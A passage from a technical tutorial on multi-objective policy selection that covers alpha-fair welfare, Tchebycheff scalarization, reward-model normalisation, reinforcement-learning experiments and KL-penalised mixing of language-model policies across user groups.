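The test for dents gives the same threshold. On this frontier s = (1 − p)/p, which equals (u_1/u_2)^(−1/2), so the slope in the new coordinates is (u_1/u_2)^(alpha−1/2). This slope rises along the frontier only if alpha is above 1/2. Below that value, positive weights can select only end points.

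Weighted Nash welfare also works for any larger number of devices. Device i succeeds when it transmits and all the others are silent, so if the weights sum to 1, the weighted sum of log rates is

Σ_i [w_i log p_i + (1 − w_i) log(1 − p_i)].

Each term depends on only one device's probability and is largest when p_i = w_i. These probabilities sum to 1, as Pareto-optimality requires, so each set of positive weights selects the frontier point whose transmission probabilities equal those weights.

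### Reaching D

If the planner must commit to one of the four policies, no unweighted sweep selects D. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and alpha = 1, the scores are:

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | 0.6 log u_1 + 0.4 log u_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1.382 |
| D | 7 | 1.8 | **1.403** |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1.386 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 0.921 |

D wins narrowly, and at this alpha it is optimal only when group 1's weight is between about 0.588 and 0.622, so a coarse grid of weights could easily miss it. When alpha is below about 0.875, D is not optimal for any weights.

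For a finite list of policies, a high enough alpha always makes every Pareto-optimal policy reachable with some weights. Neussel and Stein credit this result to White (1988), and a short argument explains it. To select u at an alpha above 1, set w_i = u_i^(alpha−1). Maximising weighted welfare then means minimising

Σ_i (u_i/v_i)^(alpha−1)

over the policies v on the list. The sum equals n at v = u. Any other policy with a different utility vector gives some group less than u does, so at least one ratio u_i/v_i exceeds 1. As alpha grows, that term eventually exceeds n by itself.

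It does so once alpha is above 1 + log n / log(u_i/v_i). In the four-policy example, comparing A with D gives the highest threshold. The ratio there is 10/7, so any alpha above 2.94 is sufficient for all four policies. This bound is conservative, since D is already reachable at 0.875. It also requires comparing every pair of policies, and Neussel and Stein observe that finding all the undominated policies takes about as many comparisons. The bound therefore saves no work when the planner already has a list of policies.

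### Frontiers that no power can straighten

For continuous frontiers, the best-known result is by Duan Li (1996), who studied costs raised to a power p. If we take 1/u_i as group i's cost, minimising a weighted sum of costs to the power p is the same as maximising weighted alpha-fair welfare at alpha = p + 1. As Neussel and Stein state Li's result, every point on the frontier is optimal for some weights if all costs are positive, the frontier is the graph of a twice continuously differentiable function, and p is sufficiently large. Goh and Yang, in *Convexification of a noninferior frontier* (1998), derived lower bounds on the power needed, but computing them requires optimising over the frontier that the planner is trying to find.

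The smoothness condition matters in practice because frontiers often have kinks. Suppose the planner may mix A with C, or B with C, but not A with B. The frontier is then two segments meeting at an inward corner at C. Moving from C towards A gives group 1 two units for each unit group 2 loses, and moving towards B does the reverse. Because the two groups have equal utilities at C, the first move raises welfare unless group 2's weight is at least twice group 1's, and the second raises it unless group 1's weight is at least twice group 2's. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, so C is not optimal at any finite alpha.

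In the slope test, s falls abruptly at C while u_1/u_2 stays at 1, so raising the ratio to a power cannot offset the fall. C is still the maximin policy in this problem. Reaching other inward corners requires putting weights inside the minimum, as the Tchebycheff method in the next section does.

Neussel and Stein replace Li's condition on the whole frontier with conditions on a single point. They assume linear constraints on the available decisions and smooth costs. A properly efficient point can then be reached with a high enough power if no other decision does at least as well on every cost and a second-order condition holds. They leave open whether one power can be high enough for all properly efficient points, and whether a planner could compute it. Raising alpha on a dented frontier may therefore make more policies reachable, but a planner generally can't tell in advance when the coverage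 is complete.

### Hidden weights in the units

Suppose that someone records group i's utility in different units, multiplying every value by c. Its term in the welfare sum becomes

w_i × (c × u_i)^(1−alpha) / (1−alpha) = c^(1−alpha) × w_i × u_i^(1−alpha) / (1−alpha).

Multiplying a group's utilities by c has the same effect as multiplying its weight by c^(1−alpha). If c > 1, this gives the group more weight when alpha is below 1 and less when alpha is above 1, because the larger numbers then make the group look better off. At alpha = 1, it only adds a constant, w_i log c, so the best policy stays the same.

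For mixtures of A and B, the unweighted sweep selected (5.5, 5.5) at every alpha above 0. If we double group 2's recorded utilities and leave the policies alone, it selects the following, in the original units:

| alpha | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.67 | 7.33 |
| 1 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 6.44 | 4.56 |
| → infinity | 7.33 | 3.67 |

The spread in these results comes entirely from the units of utility, but a planner who saw only the results might conclude that efficiency and fairness conflict sharply in this problem.

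*On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores* (Eckart, Psomas and Verma, 2024) gives a more extreme case. Two people share ten goods, each worth 1 to the first person and a billion to the second. Maximising the total gives everything to the second person, maximising the minimum gives the first person nine goods, and maximising Nash welfare gives each person five. If the goods were divisible, the first person would receive 9% of them at alpha = 0.9 and 87% at alpha = 1.1, so most of the change occurs close to alpha = 1.

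Nash made this indifference to units an axiom of his bargaining solution. Chen and Hooker object that the axiom arguably rules out the comparisons between people that a judgement of fairness requires. Indifference to units is an advantage when the units are arbitrary, but the objection is persuasive when they are meaningful. For example, if both groups' utilities are measured in years of healthy life, a planner should want a tenfold difference to count.

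### Where zero is

Moving the zero point of utility also changes the sweep, and it can change the selected policy even at alpha = 1. For the planner who can mix (9, 2), (6, 4) and (4, 5), alpha = 1 selects (6, 4). After adding 10 to both groups' utilities, alpha = 1 selects the policy whose original utilities are (8.5, 2.33). After adding 100 instead, it selects the policy whose original utilities are (9, 2). The relative weight that alpha-fair welfare puts on each group's gains depends on the ratio of their utilities, and adding a large constant to both brings that ratio close to 1.

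Adding different constants to the two groups' utilities makes the sweep favour one group. If we add 3 to group 1's utilities in the A-B example, every alpha above 0 selects (4, 7), where both recorded utilities are now 7.

This matters for reward models, which developers of language models train to predict which of two responses a person will prefer. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, is

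Pr(the person prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))).

Only the difference between the two rewards appears in the formula, so adding the same constant to all of a group's rewards leaves every prediction unchanged. The constant can differ between prompts. If the policy doesn't affect which prompts arrive, these constants add the same amount to the group's expected reward under every policy. Comparisons therefore cannot determine a group's zero point, and each group's constants can be chosen independently of the other groups'.

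The formula fixes a scale, since a reward difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the higher-reward option is chosen. But that scale reflects how consistently people choose as well as how much they care. If a group's members often disagree, its reward differences will be small even if each member has strong preferences.

Alpha-fair welfare requires positive utilities. Kim and colleagues, for instance, assume that all rewards lie between two positive bounds. A developer can meet this requirement by adding a constant to each group's rewards, but the constants then affect which policy each alpha selects.

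### Comparing the repairs

Subtracting a baseline removes the unknown constant. Let d_i be group i's utility under some reference policy, such as the current one. The welfare function is then applied to u_i − d_i, where the constant cancels because it appears in both terms. Bargaining theory uses the same subtraction in maximising the product of the u_i − d_i, where d_i is party i's utility if negotiations fail.

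The baseline also acts as a floor, because alpha-fair welfare is undefined for a group that falls below it. Chen and Hooker warn that an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair outcome. With a baseline of (3, 0) in the A-B example, every alpha above 0 selects (7, 4), which preserves group 1's whole advantage.

Normalised means put people's utilities on a common scale. Eckart and colleagues divide each person's utility by the value that person places on all the goods together, then take the generalised mean. In the ten-goods example, each good is now worth 0.1 to both people, and every alpha above 0 gives them five each. For divisible goods, they prove that every alpha of at least 1 gives each of n people at least 1/n of the value they place on all the goods. For any alpha below 1, this guarantee can fail even with two people and two goods.

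The guarantee extends to policies if we divide each group's utility by the most it could get. Suppose the attainable set is convex and utilities are non-negative. Let x be the optimum in these normalised units, and let m be the group with the lowest x. Some attainable policy gives group m a normalised utility of 1 and the others at least 0. Since moving towards that policy cannot raise welfare,

x_m^(−alpha) ≤ Σ_i x_i^(1−alpha) ≤ n × x_m^(1−alpha).

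The second inequality holds because x_i^(1−alpha) does not increase with x_i when alpha is at least 1. Dividing by x_m^(1−alpha) gives 1/x_m ≤ n, so even the lowest group gets at least 1/n of its maximum.

Eckart and colleagues also find that, with more than two people and indivisible goods, the normalised objectives can fail even a relaxed version of this guarantee when alpha is above 1. A normalised objective depends on what each group could have had as well as on what it gets. Adding a policy that nobody would choose can therefore change which policy is best, if the added policy raises one group's maximum.

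The exponential family, −Σ_i exp(−κ × u_i), accepts negative utilities, and adding the same constant to every group's utility doesn't change how it ranks policies. It can also remove dents in the frontier, since Li and Biswal proved in 1998 that taking exponentials of the costs can make a frontier convex. But adding b_i to one group's utility multiplies that group's weight by exp(−κ × b_i). Utilities from reward models include a separate unknown constant for each group, so the exponential family gives those groups unknown weights.

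| Method | Unknown constant per group | Unknown scale per group | Negative utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha = 1, no repair | changes the result | no effect | not allowed |
| Subtract a baseline | removed | changes the result, except at alpha = 1 | allowed if above the baseline |
| Divide by the maximum | changes the result | removed | not allowed |
| Exponential family | acts as a weight | changes the result | allowed |

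Combining the first two repairs removes both unknowns. The planner subtracts the baseline and divides by the largest gain that the group could get:

(u_i − d_i) / (u_i^max − d_i).

Maximising the smallest of these fractions gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution when some Pareto-optimal policy makes all the fractions equal. Chen and Hooker describe that solution as minimising each party's relative concession. Lower values of alpha give less egalitarian versions of it. For reward models learned from comparisons, this combination seems the safest choice if the developer can defend the baseline and estimate each group's maximum. If some groups must be allowed to fall below the baseline, the developer can apply the exponential family to the same fractions.

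### What unequal weights give up

Unequal weights violate equal treatment of the groups, which is one of the axioms that single out the generalised means. A and B contain the same two numbers in opposite order, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 at alpha = 1 they score 1.38 and 0.92. A transfer from a better-off group to a worse-off one also no longer always raises welfare. With these weights, the planner prefers (6.6, 4.4) to (5.5, 5.5).

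Group size is the most natural justification. If group i has m_i members who each have utility u_i, adding up alpha-fair welfare over individuals gives

Σ_i m_i × u_i^(1−alpha) / (1−alpha).

Weights proportional to size treat people equally, while equal group weights give each member of a smaller group more influence. If group 1 has 600 members and group 2 has 400, size weights select D at alpha = 1. Whether that choice is fair depends on whether the planner owes equal treatment to people or to groups. A planner dividing funds between two language communities, for instance, might reasonably treat the groups equally.

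Weights that a planner finds by working backwards from a preferred policy have no such justification. On a convex frontier, the formula w_i = λ_i × u_i^alpha gives weights for any policy with positive utilities, at any alpha, so the fact that a policy maximises some weighted welfare function is no argument for it. A planner can avoid this problem by choosing the weights on independent grounds before seeing the policies, but can then no longer reach every such policy. With fixed weights, varying alpha again traces only a single curve, from the largest weighted total to the same maximin point as before.

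## Aiming at a chosen policy with a reference point

When the planner may mix C with A or with B, but not A with B, no weights on the terms of a welfare sum select C. Tchebycheff scalarization (also spelt Chebyshev) can select it, because the score of a policy depends on one group's shortfall and not on a sum over groups. The planner picks a reference point z, gives each group a positive weight λ_i, and minimises

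T(u) = max_i λ_i × (z_i − u_i)

over the allowed policies. The usual reference point is the ideal point, which lists the most that each group could get if the planner cared about no other group. In the running example this is (10, 10), which no policy attains. The planner is free to choose the weights λ_i, which need not be a normal vector to the frontier.

### Why a right angle fits into a dent

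A policy scores t or less exactly when every group i gets at least z_i − t/λ_i. On a plot for two groups, these policies fill a region with a right-angled corner at the lower left. As t falls, the corner moves towards z and the region shrinks, and the optimum is the last attainable point left inside. With linear weights, a straight line moves across the plot instead, and the last attainable points it touches are A or B, never a point in the dent between them.

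The same geometry shows how to aim. Take any Pareto-optimal vector x that lies below z for every group, and set

λ_i = 1/(z_i − x_i).

Then x scores 1. Any vector that scores 1 or less gives every group at least as much as x does, so it either equals x or dominates it. Nothing dominates x, so x is the only optimum. This argument holds for any shape of attainable set, including sets with inward corners and short lists of separate policies.

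To aim at D, whose utilities are (7, 1.8), the planner divides group 1's shortfall by 3 and group 2's by 8.2.

| Policy | Group 1's shortfall / 3 | Group 2's shortfall / 8.2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 1) | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| D (7, 1.8) | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| C (4, 4) | 2 | 0.73 | 2 |
| B (1, 10) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A planner who already knows D's utilities hardly needs a method for finding D. But x can also be a set of utilities the planner hopes for without knowing of a policy that provides them, and the planner can then use the best score to judge how realistic that hope was. If the best score is above 1, no policy gives every group as much as x, and if it is below 1, some policy gives every group more. For instance, if the planner may mix A and B, the best score with D's weights is 0.80, at about (7.6, 3.4), which is better than D for both groups.

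The planner can also sweep the weights without any target. With weight w on group 1 and 1 − w on group 2, the scores are:

| w | A | D | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 7.38 | 5.4 | **0.9** |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 5.74 | 4.2 | **2.7** |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 | **3** | 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | **2.46** | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 | **0.9** | 2.7 | 5.4 | 8.1 |

The same five values of w produce all four policies here, whereas they produced only A and B as linear weights. D is optimal for w between about 0.58 and 0.75, a much wider range than under weighted Nash welfare.

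Flat parts of the frontier don't cause ties either. If the planner can mix A and B, a weight of w on group 1 selects the mixture that draws A with probability w, so evenly spaced weights give evenly spaced policies.

At A, group 1 already has its maximum, so z_1 − x_1 is zero and group 1's weight is undefined. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by adding a small positive number ι to every entry of the ideal point. With ι = 0.1, the weights for aiming at A are 10 and 0.11.

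### Ties and how to break them

Qiu and colleagues prove that a policy is weakly Pareto-optimal exactly when it minimises T for some strictly positive weights, and that a unique minimiser is always Pareto-optimal. They also prove that some subset of the weight vectors selects exactly the Pareto-optimal policies. For each vector in this subset, every group's utility is the same under all the minimisers. Both results hold whether or not policies may be stochastic. The aiming formula identifies this subset as the weights 1/(z_i − x_i), rescaled to sum to 1, for Pareto-optimal x.

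A planner who sweeps a grid doesn't know which of its weights belong to that subset. Suppose the running example had another policy, E, with utilities (9, 1). A dominates E, but with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, both score 1.8, and every other policy scores more. Group 2's shortfall of 9 determines both scores, so group 1's extra unit under A has no effect. Maximin had the same flaw. Qiu and colleagues suggest that weakly Pareto-optimal policies are often acceptable in practice, but that is hard to accept for E, which gives group 1 one unit less than A and group 2 no more.

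The augmented version adds a small multiple of the total shortfall:

T_ρ(u) = max_i λ_i × (z_i − u_i) + ρ × Σ_i (z_i − u_i), for ρ > 0.

With the extra term, any gain to any group lowers the score, so every minimiser is Pareto-optimal. At ρ = 0.01, A scores 1.89 and E scores 1.90. The term also widens the right angle slightly, so a large ρ can again make policies in narrow dents unreachable. With the weights that aim at D, A scores lower than D once ρ exceeds about 0.044. A planner who can run two optimisations can avoid choosing ρ by first minimising T and then maximising total utility among the policies that tie.

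The smooth version, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the maximum with

S_μ(u) = μ × log Σ_i exp(λ_i × (z_i − u_i) / μ), for μ > 0.

S_μ is at least T and at most T + μ log n, where n is the number of groups. Minimising S_μ is the same as maximising −Σ_i exp(λ_i z_i/μ) × exp(−(λ_i/μ) × u_i). This is the exponential welfare family from earlier sections, with group weights and a separate κ = λ_i/μ for each group.

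The exponential form explains most of the proven results about the smooth version. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, show that when the attainable set is a polytope, each set of positive weights has exactly one optimal utility vector, and it is Pareto-optimal. Uniqueness follows from strict concavity, as it does under alpha-fair welfare, and requires only that the attainable set be convex. Kubo and colleagues also prove that every Pareto-optimal vector is optimal for some positive weights. As long as no weight falls below a fixed positive level, a small change in the weights moves the optimum by at most a constant multiple of that change.

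Smoothing does change which policy a given set of weights selects. For mixtures of A and B, the probability of drawing A is

q = w + (μ/9) × log(w/(1 − w)),

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. At w = 0.7, the exact method selects (7.3, 3.7). With μ = 0.1 the optimum is (7.4, 3.6), with μ = 1 it is (8.1, 2.9), and for μ above about 3.2 it is A, which linear weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would also select.

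If the planner must commit to one policy, too much smoothing can make a policy unreachable. With the weights that aim at D, A beats D unless μ is below about 0.14. Qiu and colleagues prove that for deterministic policies there is always a threshold below which the smooth version finds all the Pareto-optimal policies and no others, but their proposition doesn't give its value.

### Links to welfare and bargaining

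The reference point does not have to be above the attainable set. With z at zero, minimising T is the same as maximising min_i λ_i × u_i, a weighted form of maximin. To aim at D from zero, the planner sets λ_i = 1/x_i and picks the policy whose smallest u_i/x_i is largest. This smallest value is 1 for D, 0.57 for C, 0.56 for A and 0.14 for B.

Weighted maximin is also the alpha-to-infinity end of weighted alpha-fairness, provided that the weights multiply the utilities themselves:

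Σ_i (λ_i × u_i)^(1−alpha) / (1−alpha).

In the notation of the previous section, this means w_i = λ_i^(1−alpha). The weights have to change with alpha because fixed weights lose their effect as alpha grows. Setting λ_i = 1/x_i gives w_i = x_i^(alpha−1), the weights that make any Pareto-optimal policy on a finite list reachable at a high enough alpha. Aiming from a reference point of zero is the limit of this method as alpha goes to infinity.

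With a baseline d and weights λ_i = 1/(z_i − d_i), the score becomes

max_i (z_i − u_i)/(z_i − d_i) = 1 − min_i (u_i − d_i)/(z_i − d_i).

Minimising it therefore maximises the smallest fraction, which is the rule used by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in the previous section. Suppose the planner may mix A and B and the baseline is (3, 0). Group 1 could get at most 10. Group 2 could get at most 8, because more would push group 1 below its baseline. The solution is (6.7, 4.3), where each group gets 53% of its possible gain. Alpha-fair welfare after subtracting the same baseline selects (7, 4), which is slightly better for group 1.

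Another use of the ideal point is to drop the weights and vary an exponent, minimising

Σ_i (z_i − u_i)^p, for p ≥ 1.

This is the regret family that Freimer and Yu studied. At p = 1 the best policy has the largest total. Like alpha-fair welfare, the family normally traces only a path. On the two-group ellipse u_1² + 4u_2² = 4, where the ideal point is (2, 1), the path is short:

| p | Group 1 | Group 2 |
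|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.55 |
| → infinity | 1.60 | 0.60 |

Varying alpha starts at the same point but continues to (0.89, 0.89). Varying p ends much earlier because it equalises the groups' shortfalls, and group 1's ideal is twice group 2's.

On the three-group ellipsoid, no p of 1 or more reaches (0.5, 0.3, 0.156), which the unweighted alpha sweep also missed. The implied weights of this family are proportional to (z_i − u_i)^(p−1), where z_i − u_i is group i's shortfall, so a group with a larger shortfall never has a smaller weight. At this point the shortfalls are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.094, but the normal vector gives the most weight to group 3, which has the smallest shortfall. Tchebycheff weights of 2, 5 and 10.7 select the point directly.

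With an achievement function, the planner keeps the weights fixed and moves the reference point, which represents what the planner hopes for. Suppose the planner hopes for (8, 4) and weights the groups equally. The scores are 2.2 for D, 3 for A, 4 for C and 7 for B, so D comes closest. If policies can be mixed, the optimum is (7.5, 3.5), half a unit short for each group. If the reference point is too modest, the best score is negative and every group gets more than the planner hoped for. Planners may find a reference point easier to use than weights, because they can state it in units of utility and revise it after seeing the result.

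Normal-boundary intersection, which Das and Dennis published in 1998, is a boundary-intersection method. The planner takes evenly spaced points between the policies that are best for each group and moves outwards along a line from each point until reaching the edge of the attainable set. The resulting policies are well spread if the frontier is smooth. However, the edge of a dented set can include dominated points, and if there are only a few separate policies, a line may miss all of them.

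### Learning a policy for given weights

The maximum in T makes learning difficult because a small change in the policy can change which group determines the score. Qiu and colleagues replace it with a weighted average, much as Park, Byeon and colleagues did for maximin. The largest term equals the highest average that any non-negative numbers v_i summing to 1 can produce, so the planner's problem becomes

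min over policies, max over v, of Σ_i v_i × λ_i × (z_i − u_i).

The ideal point is usually unknown too, so for each group the algorithm learns an extra policy that serves only that group, and uses that policy's utility as an estimate of z_i. In each round, the algorithm raises v_i for groups with large weighted shortfalls, updates the extra policies, and then finds the best main policy for the linear weights v_i × λ_i. It adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried, so that it explores them.

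The output is a mixture policy that picks one of the rounds' policies uniformly at random. The A-B example shows why a mixture is necessary. With λ = (0.7, 0.3), every round ends with either A or B. Group 2's weighted shortfall under A is 2.7, and group 1's under B is 6.3. The updates to v cancel when A appears in 70% of the rounds, because 0.7 × 2.7 = 0.3 × 6.3. The average over the rounds is then (7.3, 3.7), which no single round's policy comes close to.

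The guaranteed error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The algorithm must also explore again for each new set of weights. Qiu and colleagues therefore give a second version, which first explores wherever its estimates are least certain and then uses the stored data to compute policies for any number of weights. Its bound has an extra factor of H², where H is the number of steps in an episode, but avoids a factor of n, the number of groups. For two groups and ten steps, exploring once has the better bound when the planner wants more than about 50 sets of weights. These are worst-case bounds, so the break-even point in practice could be quite different.

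Kubo and colleagues use the smooth version to avoid the final mixture. In each round, their algorithm uses the implied weights at the current policy as linear weights and improves the policy, with a penalty for moving far from the previous one. The penalty stops the policy from jumping to a corner. If the rewards and transition probabilities are known, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k rounds, and the result is one stochastic policy.

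### What learning algorithms have reached

In experiments, Tchebycheff scalarization has often missed policies that it can reach in theory. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (multi-objective reinforcement learning), tested it on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem with a non-convex frontier. A submarine chooses among ten treasures, aiming to maximize treasure and minimize time, and the more valuable treasures are further away.

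The experiment compared three algorithms. Two are versions of one algorithm that estimates future reward separately for each objective; one version chooses actions by a linear score and the other by a Chebyshev score. Each version was trained with eleven sets of weights, for 400,000 steps per set. The third algorithm, Pareto Q-learning, needs no weights because it keeps many undominated reward vectors at once. Over ten trials, the linear version ended with 2 of the 10 listed solutions, the Chebyshev version with 3 and Pareto Q-learning with 9.

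The linear version found only the nearest and the farthest treasure, as the theory of dents predicts. Pareto Q-learning probably did better than its score suggests. It missed a solution with a discounted treasure value of 6.78 and a discounted time penalty of 7.46. On the game's standard map, another treasure, worth 16 and nine steps away, dominates that solution, with a higher value (6.89) and a lower penalty (6.13) at the same discount factor. Pareto Q-learning therefore seems to have found the whole frontier.

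The right weights would let the Chebyshev version select any of the nine, so its result needs more explanation. The grid of weights accounts for part of the gap. On the standard map, an exact minimiser with the same eleven weights and the same reference, four units above the ideal point, would select five treasures, those worth 1, 5, 16, 50 and 124. The algorithm ended with three, so learning also contributed to the gap.

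One likely cause is that the algorithm applies the Chebyshev score to future rewards alone at each step. This works with linear weights, because the score of the total is the score of the past plus the score of the future, but a maximum doesn't add up this way. Suppose the reference is (10, 10), the weights are equal, and the policy has already collected (6, 0). It can now add (1, 7) or (4, 4). The totals would be (7, 7) and (10, 4), with largest shortfalls of 3 and 6, so (1, 7) is better. But the algorithm compares only future rewards, which have largest shortfalls of 9 and 6, so it picks (4, 4). Qiu and colleagues' method avoids this error because it applies T to the expected total from the start and solves only linear problems along the way.

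Shah and Jeewa say another cause is that both scalarized versions lost solutions they had found earlier in training. The number of solutions rose and fell before settling, so they doubt that too much training was the reason. They suspect that each score favours certain regions of the frontier.

Their other test, Four-Room, has three kinds of object to collect and an unknown frontier. Here the linear version did better, with a hypervolume of 71 against 49 for Chebyshev. Hypervolume is the size of the region that the policies found dominate, measured from a fixed low point. The linear version also found more solutions, although the paper's counts disagree (12 against 9 in the table, 14 against 11 in the text). Pareto Q-learning could not run because the problem has too many states. The result is compatible with the theory, which describes what an exact minimiser can reach but not how well an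 approximate algorithm will learn.

Smoothing makes learning easier but doesn't remove the difficulty with dents. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 19 problems in which an agent divides a city's resources among competing demands. Jiang and colleagues used the smooth Tchebycheff score to train a single neural network that takes the preference weights as an input. The network performed poorly where the frontier was dented and broken into separate pieces. In one problem, an objective yields no reward until production exceeds five units. The best policies either pass that threshold or spend nothing on the objective, but the network often produced a few units and wasted the resources. The optimum on such a frontier has to jump as the weights change, but a network's output tends to change gradually. Jiang and colleagues compared complete algorithms, so their results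 don't isolate the effect of the score.

Kubo and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the smooth Tchebycheff score. They ranked six methods by hypervolume on eight tasks with a finite set of actions, using eight random seeds and two million steps per run. The average rank was 4.25 for linear weights, 3.00 for a simpler method with the smooth Tchebycheff score, and 1.75 for their full algorithm, so the score seems to account for about half of the improvement in rank. On expected utility across preferences, the full algorithm ranked only slightly better than the best competing method, with an average of 3.12 against 3.38. The proofs about unique optima cover small problems with exact calculations and don't extend to these neural networks.

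Choosing μ is also difficult, because a small μ lets the worst-off objective dominate learning, while a large one makes the score nearly linear. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, adjust μ during training. Their algorithm lowers μ steadily but raises it again when the objectives conflict. It measures conflict as the share of sampled pairs of objectives whose gradients have a negative inner product. When this share exceeds 0.4, the algorithm moves its target for μ towards the maximum in proportion to the excess, so a share of 0.7 moves the target halfway there.

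In tests on a robot that searches for objects while limiting its exposure and covering the area, with eight sets of weights and five seeds, the adaptive method had an average hypervolume of 0.291, compared with 0.199 for linear weights and 0.122 for the exact Tchebycheff score. Fixed values of μ gave hypervolumes between 0.125 and 0.200.

The paper's ablations suggest that adapting μ was not decisive in these results. The adaptive method also removes conflicting parts of the gradients, which the baselines do not do. With the rest of the method unchanged, fixing μ at 5 gave 0.290, and even fixing it at 0.01 gave 0.276. Lowering μ on a schedule, without reacting to conflict, gave 0.295. Without the gradient step, the adaptive method fell to 0.187, below plain linear weights.

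## Mixing the policies of a language model

Choosing randomly between policies removes the non-convex parts of the frontier, so a planner who can mix policies needs a reference point less. A language model already chooses at random, since it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and samples one. If the planner can set these probabilities freely, the frontier is convex. But a single network may be unable to produce every combination of probabilities, and a mixture that is fair on average can still give responses that are each unfair.

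### One draw per request

Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model gives response y to prompt x, and let r_i(x, y) be group i's reward for that response. Group i's expected utility is

u_i = E_x Σ_y π(y|x) × r_i(x, y),

which is linear in the probabilities. This is the decision process of earlier sections with only one step, where the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, use the same one-step description. The convexity proof now takes one line. If a service sends each request to model A with probability q and to model B otherwise, the group utility vector is q × u_A + (1 − q) × u_B.

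*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proposes the same remedy for networks that make several kinds of prediction at once. For each input, the system picks one of two networks at random, so linear weights can reach the whole frontier.

Developers sometimes remove a model's randomness by making it always pick its most likely next word. The model is then a deterministic policy, and Qiu and colleagues showed that linear weights can miss Pareto-optimal choices in this case. Choosing at random between two such models for each request makes the frontier convex again.

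### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers seldom maximise rewards alone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they start from a reference model π_ref and subtract a penalty for moving away from it, partly because learned rewards become unreliable for responses unlike those in the training data. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_x Σ_y π(y|x) × log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

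which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Group i's penalised utility is J_i = u_i − β × KL(π‖π_ref).

The divergence is convex in π, so J_i is concave. A mixture of two models therefore gives each group a penalised utility at least as high as the average of the two models' values. This means the frontier of penalised utilities never curves inward, and linear weights still suffice to reach it. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) uses this kind of objective, a weighted sum of expected rewards minus one penalty.

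The best model for given weights has a simple form. Suppose the weights w_i sum to 1, fix a prompt, and let s(y) = Σ_i w_i × r_i(y). Then

Σ_y π(y) × s(y) − β × KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*),

where π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(s(y)/β)/Z and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π*. The unique optimum is therefore proportional to π_ref × exp(Σ_i w_i r_i/β), a formula that also appears in *MPO* (2025).

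For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with utilities (10, 1) and B with utilities (1, 10). The reference model gives each a probability of one half, and β = 3. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A scores 6.4 and B scores 4.6. The odds of A are exp(1.8/3) to 1, so its probability is 0.646 and the expected utilities are (6.81, 4.19). Without the penalty, the optimal policy for these weights would always choose A. With equal weights, A and B tie, and the penalty breaks the tie in favor of an even mixture, which has expected utilities (5.5, 5.5).

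β affects the compromise as much as the weights do. With the weights still at 0.6 and 0.4, the expected utilities are (8.72, 2.28) for β = 1 and (5.90, 5.10) for β = 10. At β = 3, varying the weights from one extreme to the other moves the expected utilities only between (1.43, 9.57) and (9.57, 1.43), because the penalty keeps the probability of each response above zero.

The formula also shows that tossing a coin between two specialised models is usually not the best compromise. Let π_1 and π_2 be the optima when all the weight is on group 1 or group 2. For weights w and 1 − w, the optimum is proportional to

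π_1(y)^w × π_2(y)^(1−w),

a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities. A random mixture uses the arithmetic mean.

The difference matters when some response suits both groups fairly well. Suppose a third response is worth (7, 7), with a uniform reference and β = 3 as before. Each specialist gives it a probability of 26%, and so does an even mixture of the two. The geometric mean gives it 45%, because neither specialist gives it a low probability. Each group's penalised utility is 5.85 under the mixture and 6.09 under the geometric mean. A mixture's penalised utilities never fall below the straight line between those of the two models, but the penalised frontier usually bulges beyond that line.

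### The alpha-fair optimum as a fixed point

Suppose all expected rewards are positive, which for learned rewards depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. The planner applies alpha-fair welfare to the expected rewards and subtracts the penalty:

Σ_i u_i^(1−alpha)/(1−alpha) − β × KL(π‖π_ref).

Adding a little probability to response y raises welfare at the rate Σ_i u_i^(−alpha) × r_i(x, y) and raises the penalty at the rate β × (log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + 1). At the optimum, the difference between these rates must be the same for every response to a given prompt. Otherwise the planner could gain by moving probability from one response to another. Solving for π gives

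π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(Σ_i w_i × r_i(x, y)/β), with w_i = u_i^(−alpha).

These are the implied weights from earlier sections, and they are the same for every prompt because u_i is an average over all prompts. The weights depend on the utilities, which depend on the model, which depends on the weights, so the optimum is a fixed point. One can start from the reference model, compute the weights, update the model and repeat.

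Suppose the reference model chooses A with probability 0.8, which gives the groups utilities of 8.2 and 2.8. For α = 1 and β = 3, repeated updates change this probability to 0.66, 0.74 and 0.70, and it then settles at 0.719, where the utilities are 7.47 and 3.53.

Raising alpha further makes this outcome less equal. The middle column of the table shows the optimum for the sum above, and the last column shows it when the planner subtracts the same penalty from the generalised mean.

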